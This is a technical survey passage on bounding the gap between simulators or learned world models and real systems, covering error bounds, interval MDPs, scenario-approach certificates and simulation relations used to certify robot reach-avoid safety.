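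Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, distinguish two simulator errors that have different remedies. They assume that the real system has a hidden state, such as dampness, which influenced the decisions of the people who produced the data. The "calibration-deployment shift" is the error that arises because the hidden state is distributed differently in deployment than in the data. More logs of the same kind leave this error unchanged, but a randomised trial, in which the choice of action does not depend on the hidden state, reduces it. "Functional misspecification" is the error that remains because the simulator does not match the pattern in its calibration data, for example because it uses Gaussian noise where the real noise is skewed. According to Parikh and colleagues, no further interaction with the real world reduces this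 second error. That holds only while the simulator keeps its form, and an engineer can still replace it with a better one.

Their analysis omits another error, which comes from treating the hidden state as if it were redrawn at every step. This treatment is reasonable if the influence of past hidden states fades quickly, but not if the hidden state persists, as when a floor stays damp all day.

They also prove that a policy which updates its model from its own experience, but never experiments, can remain permanently worse than the best policy. Their example is a mobile HIV-testing programme that sends its vans wherever the simulator predicts the most new cases, and so never collects the data needed to tell whether a low-ranked district has few cases or has merely had few tests. The lack of experiments matters less when certifying a fixed policy, because model errors in states that the real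 robot never enters cannot change its safety probability, but it does matter when someone wants to use the same model to find a better policy.

*Memphis* (2026), which builds a simulated task for an AI agent from a model's attempt at the real one, similarly distinguishes errors that more real trials would reduce from those they would not. More trials would reduce the error in estimated rates. For example, technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, which gives a 90% interval from 0.27 to 0.85, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 65 cases. Errors where the simulator departs from its file of recorded facts would remain, though audits can detect them. For situations that nobody observed, the simulator relies on assumed ranges.

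### Average error and data from another policy

A world model's training loss measures its average error over the training data, not its worst-case error. As Luo and colleagues explain, common losses are the squared distance between the predicted and observed next states and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted distributions. If a model is completely wrong about a state that makes up one in 10,000 samples, its average total variation error rises by 0.0001. A policy that spends 5% of its steps in that state has an average error of 0.05 from it, 500 times as much.

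The average error is still useful if the new policy acts much like the one that collected the data. Let a be the model's average one-step error over real runs of the data-collecting policy, and let d be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the two policies' choices of action. Then

|model probability − real probability| ≤ H · a + 2 · H · d

The first term compares the model with the real system under the old policy, which generated the data. The second bounds the error from replacing one policy with the other, which counts twice because the replacement is made once in the model and once in the real system. With H = 50, a = 0.001 and d = 0.005, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Most of it comes from the difference between the policies, even though they need not differ in more than one choice in 200.

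Simulation Lemma II has the same structure. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1, it is

|model value − real value| ≤ (√2 · γ · √m + 2√2 · √b) / (1 − γ)²

Here m is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between reality and model, and b is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. The square roots appear because the total variation distance is at most √(divergence / 2). If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took in the same state, b is infinite and the bound is vacuous. This can easily happen when a neural network trained inside the model replaces a human operator.

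### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a real reach-avoid probability of 0.90, and the model's estimates are independent and normally distributed around this value with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest will be about 0.95 on average, and its policy will still achieve only 0.90. A learning algorithm compares far more than 100 policies. Pessimistic errors do little to offset the optimistic ones, because the algorithm avoids actions that look worse than they are.

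A confidence level calculated for one policy chosen in advance doesn't apply to a policy selected from several candidates using the same data. The engineer needs either a bound that holds for all the candidates at once or fresh data collected after the selection.

*Modeling What Changes* (2026) tested a planner that used learned models to push an object to a goal, with the original simulator serving as the real system. The planner succeeded in every episode when it used that simulator for predictions, but never with either of two learned models. Random actions succeeded in 15% of episodes. The planner had queried situations outside the training data, where one of the models predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 cm without contact. Adding new input features and training on more varied data raised the planner's success rate with the other model to 23%, which was not significantly better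 than random actions.

### Events that the data never showed

Counting assigns probability 0 to any transition that never occurred in the data, which is dangerous if the missing transition is a crash. If an event has probability r per run, the probability that it never occurs in N independent runs is (1 − r)^N. For r = 0.001, this probability is 37% after 1,000 runs and falls to 1% after about 4,600. If the event does not occur in N runs, r is at most about ln(1/δ) / N with confidence 1 − δ.

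This r depends on the policy that made the test runs, and another policy may trigger the event far more often. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, measured the consequences for code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to predict the next state so that a planner can search for good actions. Three simulators stood in for the real system: a cart on a track with a wall, a pendulum with a hard stop, and an object moving in a plane with two sticky patches. The first experiments used hand-written models that were exact except for omitting the wall, the stop or the patches. A model passed the test if it reproduced every transition in 40 runs with random actions. At one position of the wall, about 1% of random runs touched it, so the formula predicts that 66% of tests miss it, and 67% of 300 tests did.

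In every episode, the planner hit the obstacle missing from its model. On the cart, the model predicted a large reward beyond the wall, so the planner drove into the wall and kept pushing until time ran out. Over 100 paired episodes, it earned 17.72, 19.96 and 19.75 fewer units of reward on the three systems than the same planner with the true dynamics, losing nearly all the available reward. The planner still hit the wall every time when it was moved further away, although the share of random runs that touched it fell from 32% to 0.24%, and the chance that none of 40 runs touched it rose from almost zero to 91%.

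The harm also depended on how the planner searched. A second type of planner used the same faulty model, but its simulated runs happened to cross the missing boundary less often, and it lost no measurable reward.

Aguilar Martín then had language models write the programs from 40 sample runs, without telling them about the obstacle. For the cart and pendulum, every sample without a collision led to a program that passed the test and misled the planner in the same way. When the sample did contain collisions, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For obstacles that were regions in a plane, none of the 156 attempts recovered the rule, even though the sample contained the evidence for it.

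Stricter matching does not make the test more likely to catch an omitted wall. The detection rate stayed the same for tolerances from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, because a model that omits the wall is exact everywhere else. A second, independent set of 40 runs does lower the chance of missing the wall, but only from 66% to 44% in the example above.

Smoothness would help more. Suppose neither the model's nor the real system's next state changes by more than L times the change in state or action. If the two differ by η at one point, they must differ by more than a tolerance τ everywhere within a distance of (η − τ) / (2L), so a large error cannot be confined to an arbitrarily small region. For the cart, where the missing wall causes an error of 4.2, passing the test rules out such an error with the chosen confidence if L is at most 5.77. But a wall stops the cart abruptly, so no finite L satisfies the assumption.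 The region certified by this argument also contained only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries.

Test runs are far more informative when they resemble what the deployed policy will do. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied board games, with the correct game program as the real system. One model omitted a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. Such a model could reach 100% accuracy on sampled random games, yet a planner using it scored 0.404 per game instead of 0.495. In a smaller game designed as a worst case, a faulty function for inferring hidden states passed all 8,156 checks, but a player using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

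### Weighting errors by their effect on safety

Total variation counts every difference between the predicted and the real next state, even differences that don't affect the robot's safety. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next image badly but can still give the exact value of every policy.

The telescoping identity for the reach-avoid probability, in the version that averages over runs of the real system, contains a more relevant quantity. For a state s with k steps left, define the value-weighted error as

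w(k, s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · V(k − 1, s′) − Σ Q(s′ | s) · V(k − 1, s′)

The gap between the model's probability and the real one is the expected sum of w along a real run. The verifier has already computed V in the model, so it can calculate the first sum in w(s) exactly. The average of V over the next states that the real robot reached from s estimates the second sum. This requires estimating only one mean, however many next states are possible.

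For example, suppose the next state can be any of 1,000 grid cells, and V is between 0.97 and 0.99 in all of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 samples determine w to within 0.001 at 99% confidence. By Weissman's inequality, bringing the total variation distance down to 0.001 takes about 350 million samples. Because V varies by only 0.02, a total variation distance of 0.05 would be enough, but even that takes about 140,000 samples.

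The saving depends on knowing that the robot cannot crash from s. If it can, V may also be 0, and Hoeffding's inequality then needs about 2.6 million samples for the same precision. Weighting therefore doesn't solve the problem of unseen events. The estimate also applies to only one policy and one safety requirement, and with a time limit there is a different V for each number of steps left. If the engineer used the same samples to build the model or choose the policy, V depends on them and the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, but a fresh set of samples avoids this problem.

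Dann and colleagues consider total variation too strict for continuous spaces, so they bound the weighted error using a Wasserstein distance. If V changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, the size of w is at most L_v times the Wasserstein distance between P and Q. This works well when V changes gradually, but a safety probability can drop from almost 1 to 0 at the edge of a cliff, which makes L_v very large or infinite.

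Their training method uses this bound to decide where to collect data. It treats simulator learning as a game in which an adversary looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, while the learner changes the simulator to reduce the difference. To find such a policy, they define an "Error-MDP", which has the real system's dynamics but rewards the agent at each step with the simulator's Wasserstein error in that state and action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn a policy that visits states and actions where the error is large. For discounted rewards, no policy's simulated and real values differ by more than γ · L_v times the highest achievable return in the Error-MDP.

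Calculating the Wasserstein error exactly requires knowing the real dynamics, so a second neural network, the critic, estimates it by learning to tell real next states from simulated ones. The algorithm collects more data where the critic estimates large errors, retrains the simulator and repeats. In a small navigation task, the initial random data had barely covered a narrow gap in a wall where a strong wind blew, and the algorithm directed further sampling there.

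Dann and colleagues tested the method on five larger control tasks, using simulated dynamics in place of the real system. In sensitive regions, such as those with ground contact or joint limits, prediction error was lower than that of a conventionally trained model by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so the standard model would have ranked higher on average error. However, the standard model was trained only on the initial, biased data, so some of the improvement may come from the additional samples rather than the new objective.

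In a further experiment, both methods had a million steps in the "real" environment, which was again a physics simulator. New policies trained only in the adversarial method's learned simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three. These results concern prediction error and reward, not certified probabilities. A guarantee would still require the coverage constant κ, which Dann and colleagues call the critical bottleneck. Collecting the data on a physical robot would also be risky, because a policy rewarded wherever the simulator is wrong is rewarded for crashes that the simulator failed to predict.

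## Verifying against every model the data allow

A bound on the one-step error describes a set of possible real systems. A verifier can certify the policy's lowest reach-avoid probability across this set, instead of subtracting an error from a finished certificate.

### Finding the worst model in the set

The usual way to write down such a set is an interval MDP, which puts a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. Any probabilities within these limits that add up to 1 form a possible next-state distribution. Papers often describe an imaginary opponent, "nature", who chooses among these distributions.

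Suppose each of the corridor robot's transition probabilities may differ from the model's by up to 0.01. The ranges are then 0.089 to 0.109 for reaching the goal, 0.89 to 0.91 for staying in the corridor, and 0 to 0.011 for a crash.

Robust value iteration is the backward recursion for V(k, s) with one change: at every step it averages over the worst distribution within the limits. A simple procedure finds that distribution:

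1. Sort the next states by value, lowest first. The crash is worth 0, the corridor V(k − 1) and the goal 1.
2. Give each next state its lower limit. This uses 0 + 0.89 + 0.089 = 0.979 and leaves 0.021.
3. Hand out the remainder from the worst next state upwards. The crash takes 0.011, its maximum, and the corridor takes the last 0.010, which brings it to 0.90. The goal stays at 0.089.

The recursion becomes V(k) = 0.089 + 0.9 · V(k − 1), which gives 0.89 · (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 0.885 after 50 steps. If the policy is not yet fixed, we can use the same recursion to choose it by taking the action with the highest worst-case value in each state.

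The occupancy bound gave exactly the same result, 0.885. The worst model the data allow shifts 0.01 of probability from the goal to the crash. That probability loses its entire value, which is what the occupancy bound assumes about every error. The probability of staying in the corridor remains 0.9, so the expected number of steps doesn't change.

Robust value iteration does better when errors do less harm than that, or when they shorten the run. For the robot that only has to survive 50 steps, it certifies the true worst-case probability, 0.575, while the overlap bound guarantees 0.556 and the occupancy bound 0.463.

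The difference can be larger if part of the route is harmless. Suppose the corridor robot starts in a storeroom where it cannot crash, and finds the door to the corridor with probability 0.1 at each step. Without a time limit, its reach-avoid probability in the model is still 0.99. It spends an average of ten steps in the storeroom and ten in the corridor, so the occupancy bound subtracts 20 × 0.01 and guarantees 0.79. If the interval MDP fixes the probability of a crash in the storeroom at 0, nature can only delay the robot there. This delay does not lower the reach-avoid probability, so the certificate is 0.89.

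Intervals can also allow more models than the engineer intended. With three next states, limits of ±0.01 on each probability allow a total variation distance of at most 0.01. With ten, five probabilities can rise by 0.01 while the other five fall by 0.01, which makes the distance 0.05.

### From continuous motion to intervals

Positions and speeds are real numbers, so an engineer has to construct the finite interval MDP before solving it. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems whose next state is a known linear function of the current state and control input, plus random noise. The noise distribution is unknown but must be the same at every step.

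Badings and colleagues partition the region of interest into cells and count anything outside it as a failure. Each action's target is the centre of one cell. An action is available in a cell only if, from every point there, some permitted control input would take the robot exactly to the target if there were no noise. The next state is then the target plus noise, wherever in the cell the robot started. They say most other methods fix a control input and follow the whole cell forward, which produces many possible distributions and an error that grows with the horizon. Working backwards from a target avoids this error but requires more control over the system's motion.

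To bound the transition probabilities, the method takes N samples of the noise, shifts them to the target and counts how many land in each cell. The limits come from the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with sampled constraints. It bounds the probability that a new sample will violate a solution fitted to the old ones. Here the "solution" is a scaled copy of the cell, just large enough to contain the samples that landed inside, and the whole calculation reduces to counting. If N_out samples missed the cell, the lower limit p solves

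β / (2N) = Σ over i from 0 to N_out of C(N, i) · (1 − p)^i · p^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N, and β is the permitted probability that the interval misses the true value. A similar equation gives the upper limit.

If all 3,200 samples land in the cell and β is 7.86 × 10⁻⁹, the lower limit is 0.991. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.945. Hoeffding's interval is slightly narrower for probabilities near one half, but safety certificates depend heavily on probabilities near 0 and 1.

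As with the counting estimates, all the intervals have to be right at once, so the method adds up their individual error probabilities (the union bound). This is why Badings and colleagues use such a tiny β for a satellite that has to dock with another while avoiding a third. The state has six variables, three each for position and velocity, and the partition has 11 × 23 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 158,125 cells. With one action per cell, there could be 25 billion different intervals. But on a regular grid a transition probability depends only on where the cell lies relative to the target, which leaves about 6.4 million. Dividing 0.05 by this number gives β, for an overall confidence of 95%.

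A model checker then solves the interval MDP. With 3,200 noise samples, the certified reach-avoid probability over 16 time steps was 0.56, and the controller succeeded in 74% of simulated runs. The interval MDP had 339 million transitions. Setting up the cells and actions took half an hour, and solving the interval MDP took about 40 minutes. With 20,000 samples, the computer's 64 GB of memory was no longer enough. A variant that merges cells with similar reach-avoid probabilities at each time step could handle 20,000 samples, and took about 20% longer than the original with 3,200 samples.

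Apart from simulation error, the difference between 0.56 and 0.74 comes from allowing for models that turned out not to apply. None of it is a sim-to-real gap, because the simulated satellite obeyed the same equations as the one in the proof.

Badings and colleagues set a transition probability to exactly 0 if no sample produced the transition, which makes the method less cautious than its formula. At the confidence used for the satellite, a cell that none of the 3,200 samples hit could still have a probability of up to 0.0085. If that cell contains an obstacle, the proof may leave out a crash risk of up to that size per step, and the 95% confidence depends on there being no such risk.

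The turbulent drone flight from the first section used the same pipeline, with six state variables, 25,515 cells and a horizon of 64 steps. Treating estimated probabilities as exact produced a false certificate in that example. The interval MDP certified the required probability of 0.75 once it had 3,200 samples, and each round of sampling and solving took between one and eight minutes. The computed controller took a longer route away from obstacles in strong turbulence and a short, narrow one in weak turbulence.

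However, β was 0.01 for each transition. Even with a single action, the error probabilities for 25,515 cells would sum to 255, so the union bound provides no overall confidence here. The certificates held in simulation, which is evidence about this example but not a guarantee.

### Unknown parameters and learned dynamics

The satellite's equations contained no unknowns apart from the noise. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) allows other unknowns. In its main example, a drone's mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Nothing is known about which values in this range are more likely, so the paper assigns them no probabilities and requires the certificate to hold for all of them.

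Because the mass is unknown, each noise sample leads to a box of possible next states rather than a single point. The probability of landing in a cell is at least the probability that the entire box lies inside it, and at most the probability that the box touches it. If 600 of 1,000 boxes lie entirely inside a cell and another 250 overlap its edge, the estimated transition probability is between 0.60 and 0.85. The allowance for sampling error widens this interval.

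In the experiment, the drone moved along a line, so its state was its position and speed. Badings and colleagues varied the drone's true mass in simulations that stood in for the real system and again used the design equations. For each starting state, they compared the certified probability of success with how often the drone succeeded. When the true mass was at the ends of the permitted range, a controller designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg succeeded less often than certified from 6% of starting states. The controller that allowed for the whole range never fell below its certified probability, even for masses well outside that range.

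The same technique can make a large system manageable. A building with five rooms and five radiators has ten state variables, and even a two-room version exhausted the computer's memory. Badings and colleagues therefore treated each room separately and replaced the influence of its neighbors with an unknown disturbance, based on a temperature difference of up to 5 °C. They also applied the method to anaesthetic delivery, with three of the patient's parameters uncertain by 10%.

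| System | State variables | Cells | Noise samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite docking | 6 | 158,125 | 3,200 | about 70 minutes |
| Drone in turbulence | 6 | 25,515 | 3,200 | 1 to 8 minutes per round |
| Drone of unknown mass | 2 | 480 | 20,000 | about 3 seconds |
| One room of the building | 2 | 7,000 | 20,000 | about 8 minutes |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 8,000 | 20,000 | not reported |

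The method found no safe controller for the anaesthetic when the initial concentration in one part of the body was above about 8 (the permitted maximum was 10). A low certificate like this is hard to interpret, because the patient may really be in danger from that starting point, or the set of models may include one that describes no real patient.

The box in this construction can cover any bounded error, not just uncertainty about a mass. For example, it can cover the error from approximating a nonlinear function with a linear one. Badings and colleagues propose extending the method to nonlinear systems this way, and say the main difficulty is finding a tight enough bound on the error.

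The box can also cover the prediction error of learned dynamics. A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a standard deviation with each prediction. Deep kernel learning first passes the input through a neural network, which helps the Gaussian process fit complicated dynamics. An engineer obtains an interval MDP by multiplying the standard deviation by a safety factor, widening the box of next states by the result, and computing the lower and upper limits as before.

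The safety factor is the weak point. The theorems that supply it assume that the real dynamics are smooth in a sense defined by the Gaussian process, with a known limit on how strongly they vary. When a neural network trained on the same data helps define smoothness, it is hard to tell whether this assumption holds. The network may also represent an unfamiliar state as similar to a familiar one, which makes the standard deviation small where it should be large.

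### Where the certificate loses probability

Cells that fit the dynamics badly can ruin a certificate before any sampling. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the states that can reach a given target form a square the size of a cell, shifted sideways by half a cell. The square therefore covers only half of each of two cells. Since an action must work from every point of a cell, no cell has any available action, and the finite model is useless even though the system is easy to steer.

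To fix this, they let an action target a group of neighboring cells. Different points of the starting cell then lead to different targets, and the model leaves open which of the resulting distributions applies. This makes more actions available but adds some uncertainty about the result of each.

Smaller cells usually raise the certified probabilities, as they did in the building when the partition was refined from 375 to 7,000 cells per room. But if a learned model has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the safety factor is 3, the box of possible next states is 12 cm wide. Once the cells are narrower than that, no box fits inside a cell, so every lower limit is 0. The worst-case calculation can then concentrate probability on the worst cells, subject only to the upper limits. Smaller cells also require more computation, because their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

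The union bound widens the intervals only modestly, even with millions of terms. Hoeffding's margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of 1/β, so going from a single interval at 95% confidence to the satellite's 6.4 million intervals makes each one only about 2.3 times as wide. About five times as many samples would offset the increase.

A much larger loss can come from treating each state separately. Robust value iteration assumes the worst distribution in each state independently of the others, a property known as rectangularity. Badings and colleagues describe it as necessary to keep the computation tractable, but it represents friction poorly because friction affects the robot everywhere.

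For example, suppose a robot has to push a crate around a bend and then over a threshold. On a slippery floor, it gets around the bend with probability 0.90 and over the threshold with probability 0.99. On a rough floor, the two probabilities are swapped. On either floor, the robot succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. In the interval MDP, however, the floor can be slippery at the bend and rough at the threshold, so the certificate is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. After ten such pairs of obstacles, the true probability is 0.32 and the certificate is 0.12.

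The drone of unknown mass has the same problem. The method computes a separate box for each cell, so it allows the drone to weigh 0.75 kg in one cell and 1.25 kg in the next. The boxes also cover every control input the drone could apply, so the method assigns the error of full thrust even to an action that needs only gentle thrust.

Dividing the parameter's range into pieces and verifying the same policy separately on each can recover some of the loss. The real value lies in one of the pieces, so the lowest result is still a valid certificate. For the crate, checking the slippery and the rough floor separately gives 0.891. However, dividing the ranges of four parameters into ten pieces each creates 10,000 combinations to verify.

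### A certificate without cells

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses the scenario approach without dividing the state space into cells. As in the satellite example, the dynamics are known but the distribution of the disturbance is unknown. The disturbance must also stay within a known bounded set, and every part of that set must have a nonzero probability of occurring.

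The proof has two parts. The first, which requires no samples, finds a robust invariant set, a region the system never leaves under any disturbance in the known set. The second shows that the system is likely to reach that region safely from outside. Wu and colleagues search for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe region and grows by at least a fixed factor γ > 1 at every step until the system arrives. As long as h keeps growing from a positive value, the system remains safe, and because h has a maximum, the system must arrive within a limited number of steps.

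The search enforces growth only for M sampled disturbances, but for all states at once. The scenario approach then guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that a new disturbance violates the growth condition with probability at most ε in any certified state. It requires

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of coefficients in h. This ε is the probability of an unexpected disturbance, rather than a total variation distance, but it accumulates by the same formula as the overlap bound. The system reaches the invariant set within K steps, without becoming unsafe, with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. From then on it is safe for ever.

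The exponent K therefore counts only the steps until arrival, no matter how long the system runs afterwards. With ε = 0.03, the guarantee is 0.97 for states that need one step, 0.86 for five and 0.63 for fifteen. To get 0.99 for fifteen steps, ε would have to be about 0.00067. In two dimensions, with a degree-4 polynomial for h, this smaller ε requires about 68,000 samples instead of 1,530.

In one two-dimensional example, the largest possible invariant set covered only 10% of the safe region, so a proof that had to work for every disturbance could certify only that 10%. Wu and colleagues certified a probability of staying safe of at least 0.8 for 43% of the region. From one starting point, their guarantee for unlimited time was 0.94, while the bound from their earlier method fell towards zero beyond 100 steps.

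They tested nine systems with up to six state variables, and computing times ranged from 23 to 975 seconds. On the six-dimensional system, 19% of the safe region had a guarantee of at least 0.8, compared with 6.5% for the invariant set alone. They used simulations of the same equations in place of the real system. In the example they checked most closely, new disturbances satisfied the growth condition with probability above 0.996 in every sampled state, compared with the 0.97 guaranteed by the theorem.

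A nonzero safety guarantee for unlimited time requires a robust invariant set within the safe region. Wu and colleagues prove that without one, the system eventually leaves the region with probability 1, from any starting state. If gusts can push a robot off any position, no amount of data will certify a nonzero probability that it stays safe forever.

### Randomised simulators

An interval MDP is infeasible for a walking robot with dozens of joints. Engineers often use domain randomisation instead, training the policy in many copies of a simulator with different values of friction, mass or motor strength. The copies form a set of models like the ones above, but ordinary training maximises average performance over the set. A policy with a high average can still fail every time on a few of the simulated floors, and the real floor may match one of them.

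SPiDR, a method published in 2025, makes domain randomisation more pessimistic. During training, it measures how much the simulators' predictions of the next state differ for the same state and action. It adds a multiple of this difference to the safety cost, which the policy must keep below a limit. The policy learns to avoid situations in which its safety depends on the value of an unknown parameter. The method requires little change to an existing training program.

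The reasoning follows the Wasserstein bound on the value-weighted error, except that L_v now limits how fast the expected future safety cost changes with the state. If the real next state is no further from the simulated one than the simulators are from each other, L_v times their disagreement bounds the increase in expected cost caused by the model error at that step. This bounds the expected total cost but does not certify a reach-avoid probability, and L_v is hard to obtain for contact with the ground.

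Disagreement between simulators is also an unreliable sign of an error they all share. If every simulator omits the same wall, their predictions about what lies behind it match and the penalty is 0.

### Whether the real system is in the set

All these certificates depend on the real system being in the set, and the confidence level doesn't measure the probability that it is. In the satellite example, 95% is the probability that the sampled noise was representative, assuming the equations are exact and the noise is independent from one step to the next. A gust that lasts for several steps violates the independence assumption.

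Badings and colleagues allow the samples to come from experiments, historical data or a detailed simulator. If they come from a simulator, the intervals contain the simulator's transition probabilities at the stated confidence, but they may not contain the real ones. A bound on the mismatch between simulator and reality, such as a simulation-gap function, could be used to widen the intervals to cover the real probabilities, but the certificate would then also depend on the assumptions behind that bound.

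How well an engineer can check containment depends on how the set is described. A range of masses is easy to check by weighing the drone, but weighing doesn't help if the drone carries a load on a rope, because a swinging load does not behave like any fixed mass. Limits on a disturbance are easy to refute while the system is running, because a single reliable measurement outside them proves that the set was too small. Finding no such measurements is weaker evidence that the set is large enough, especially if the logs cover only calm days.

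Probability intervals take more data to check. For the corridor robot, the upper limit on the crash probability was 0.011 per step. Thirty crashes in 1,000 steps would almost certainly mean the limit was wrong, because the chance of that many crashes would be only about two in a million if it were right. To confirm the limit at 95% confidence, the engineer would need about 270 steps in the corridor without a crash. Repeating this in each of the satellite's 158,125 cells would take 43 million steps, even before correcting for testing so many cells at once.

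A certificate can still hold when the real system lies outside the set of models. The drone's controller met its certificate with masses well outside the permitted range, because the proof had allowed for combinations of events that never occurred. But this extra margin is a by-product of the method's conservatism, and its size is unknown for any particular system outside the set. An engineer who makes the method less conservative, by splitting the parameter range or collecting more samples, also loses some of that margin.

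## Relating systems whose states or dynamics differ

For physical motion, the one-step error ε can be useless even when the model is excellent. If two noise-free motions differ at all, as with the simulated and real robots that stopped 1 cm apart, ε equals 1 and the overlap bound is vacuous after one step.

Noise makes the distributions overlap, and larger noise makes them overlap more. If the simulated and the real position both have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and their means differ by m, the total variation distance is 2Φ(m / 2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a difference of 1 mm, this gives 0.04 if σ is 1 cm and over 0.9999 if σ is 0.1 mm. A more precise robot therefore gets a worse certificate from the same modelling error. Even a distance of 0.04 at each step allows a gap of 0.87 over 50 steps.

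### Telling real runs from simulated ones

A classifier can show that the distance between a simulator and reality is at least a certain size. An engineer records runs of the same policy from the same starting state in both systems, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on new runs, half of them real. Let A be the set of runs that the classifier labels "real", with probability P(A) in the simulator and Q(A) in reality. Its accuracy is

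a = ½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A))

so Q(A) − P(A) = 2a − 1. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, so for whole runs it is at least 2a − 1.

At 95% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.9. If the runs last 100 steps, the one-step error must then be at least 0.023 in some state. Subtracting the distance from a certificate of 0.985 leaves at most 0.085. If the 95% accuracy was measured on 1,000 test runs, sampling error lowers the bound on the distance to 0.82, at 95% confidence.

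A classifier may be able to tell simulated runs from real ones even when the simulator is safe to rely on. It may have recognised the grain of a real camera image, which has no effect on whether the robot crashes. Giving it only the robot's distance from the wall removes such clues. If it is given only whether each run ended in a crash, the distance between the simulated and real distributions is the difference in crash probability. Low accuracy does not prove that the simulator matches reality, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

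### How a small displacement grows

A more suitable bound measures the error in centimetres. Let f(x) be the model's next state under the policy and g(x) the real system's, and suppose for now that both are deterministic. Let c be the largest distance between f(x) and g(x) over all states x, and let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states.

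If the model is in state x and the real system in state y, a distance D apart, then after one more step

distance from f(x) to g(y) ≤ distance from f(x) to f(y) + distance from f(y) to g(y) ≤ L · D + c

Both systems start in the same state, so after H steps they are at most

c · (1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = c · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

apart. For L = 1 the sum is c · H, and for L below 1 it never exceeds c / (1 − L). The same formula bounds the Wasserstein distance between two random systems, provided that c and L limit the Wasserstein distances between next-state distributions.

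A robot that removes a tenth of its sideways error at every step has L = 0.9. An uncorrected tilting pole falls faster the further it leans, so L is above 1, for instance 1.1. An error of 1 mm per step gives the following bounds.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 15.9 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.16 m |
| 100 | 10.0 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

In the contracting case, the bound is useful over any horizon. In the expanding case, a more accurate model helps little. If the task tolerates a displacement of 10 cm and the model's error is 1 mm per step, the bound covers 25 steps at L = 1.1. Reducing the error to 0.1 mm per step extends this only to 48 steps, whereas at L = 1 it would extend the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000.

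A safety margin turns a bound on displacement into a safety guarantee. If the contracting robot always stays 1 cm further from the wall in the model than it needs to, the real robot never touches the wall. This reasoning requires a bound that holds in every run, but a Wasserstein bound holds only on average. An average displacement of 1 cm still allows a probability of 0.1 that the two robots are 10 cm apart at a given step. Adding up these probabilities over the 50 steps bounds the probability that this happens at some step by 4.1, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. Doob's inequality for random processes gives a tighter bound, but still allows a probability of 0.5.

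### Reading a horizon off the model's Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant L often greatly overestimates how fast errors grow because it describes the worst direction in the worst state. The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, shows how one step stretches or shrinks a tiny displacement in each direction. Multiplying the Jacobians along a run gives the average growth rates, called Lyapunov exponents. A displacement in a direction with exponent λ grows by a factor of about e^λ per step, so it stays within a tolerance for a number of steps proportional to ln(tolerance / displacement) / λ.

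In 2026, researchers proposed using a world model's Jacobian to calculate in advance how many steps of its predictions to trust. The calculated horizon was tight for systems in which every direction clearly stretches or shrinks. The method gives no horizon for other systems. On a learned model with 40 variables, a network with the system's cyclic symmetry built in reproduced the full set of growth rates almost exactly (R² of 0.98 to 0.99), while standard dense and recurrent networks did not. The horizon also helped to decide when to use a limited number of new observations. For publicly available world models without built-in symmetry, the growth rates provide only a candidate horizon, which is then corrected or rejected by comparing it with held-out data.

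That comparison is essential because the model's Jacobian contains no information about c, the error that the mismatch between model and reality adds at each step. The Jacobian can supply L, since the derivation above needs the Lipschitz constant of only one of the two systems. But a model that omits a wall can have a small Jacobian at the place where the real robot hits it.

### Pairing the states of two systems

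All these distances assume that the two systems have the same kind of state. A simplified model may describe a vehicle with one variable where the real system has three, so one state can't be subtracted from the other. Engineers can instead specify which model states correspond to which real states and prove that the correspondence still holds after each step.

The strict version of this idea, bisimulation, pairs only states that behave identically. As Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, explain, an arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can destroy it. Sofie Haesaert, Sadegh Soudjani and Alessandro Abate introduced a more tolerant version in 2017, the (ε, δ)-stochastic simulation relation. To avoid confusion with the one-step error, η replaces their ε below, and δ is a probability of losing the correspondence rather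 than a confidence parameter. The relation has three conditions:

1. The two starting states form a pair.
2. In every pair, the outputs that matter for the task, such as the robot's position, differ by at most η.
3. For every pair and every action in the model, there is an action for the real system after which the next states again form a pair with probability at least 1 − δ.

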